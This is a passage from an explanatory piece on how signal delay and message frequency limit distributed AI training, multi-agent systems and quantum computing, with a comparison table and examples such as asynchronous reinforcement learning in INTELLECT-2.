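Agents that work together also depend on one another's messages, though signal delay is seldom what slows them down. Sandberg's ratio S makes it possible to compare them with other systems:

| System | Signal delay | Time between exchanges | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model layers spread over 4,800 km | 24 milliseconds | 9 microseconds | 2,700 |
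| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Epoch AI's 23 training sites | 24 milliseconds | 4.8 seconds | 0.005 |
| Agents on opposite sides of the world, sending three messages an hour | 100 milliseconds | 20 minutes | 0.00008 |

OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem averaged three messages an hour. At that rate, they could have run anywhere on Earth with almost no loss of time. But if thousands of agents had to edit the same file, they would have to take turns or merge conflicting changes, much like processors that share a memory.

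In quantum computing, error correction uses extra qubits to overcome part of a physical limit, and better methods can reduce the number needed. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA encryption key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. By 2025, Gidney had lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Part of the reduction comes from letting the calculation run longer, just as a developer with more time can train a larger model on the same chips.

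Training is also becoming more like running copies of a model. In reinforcement learning, many instances of a model attempt problems, a program scores the results, and the developer updates the weights to favour the better attempts. The instances work separately and don't have to be synchronized, because they can use weights that are two to five updates old. In INTELLECT-2, a training run on over 800 machines across the internet, the instances generating attempts used four times as much computing as the chips updating the weights.
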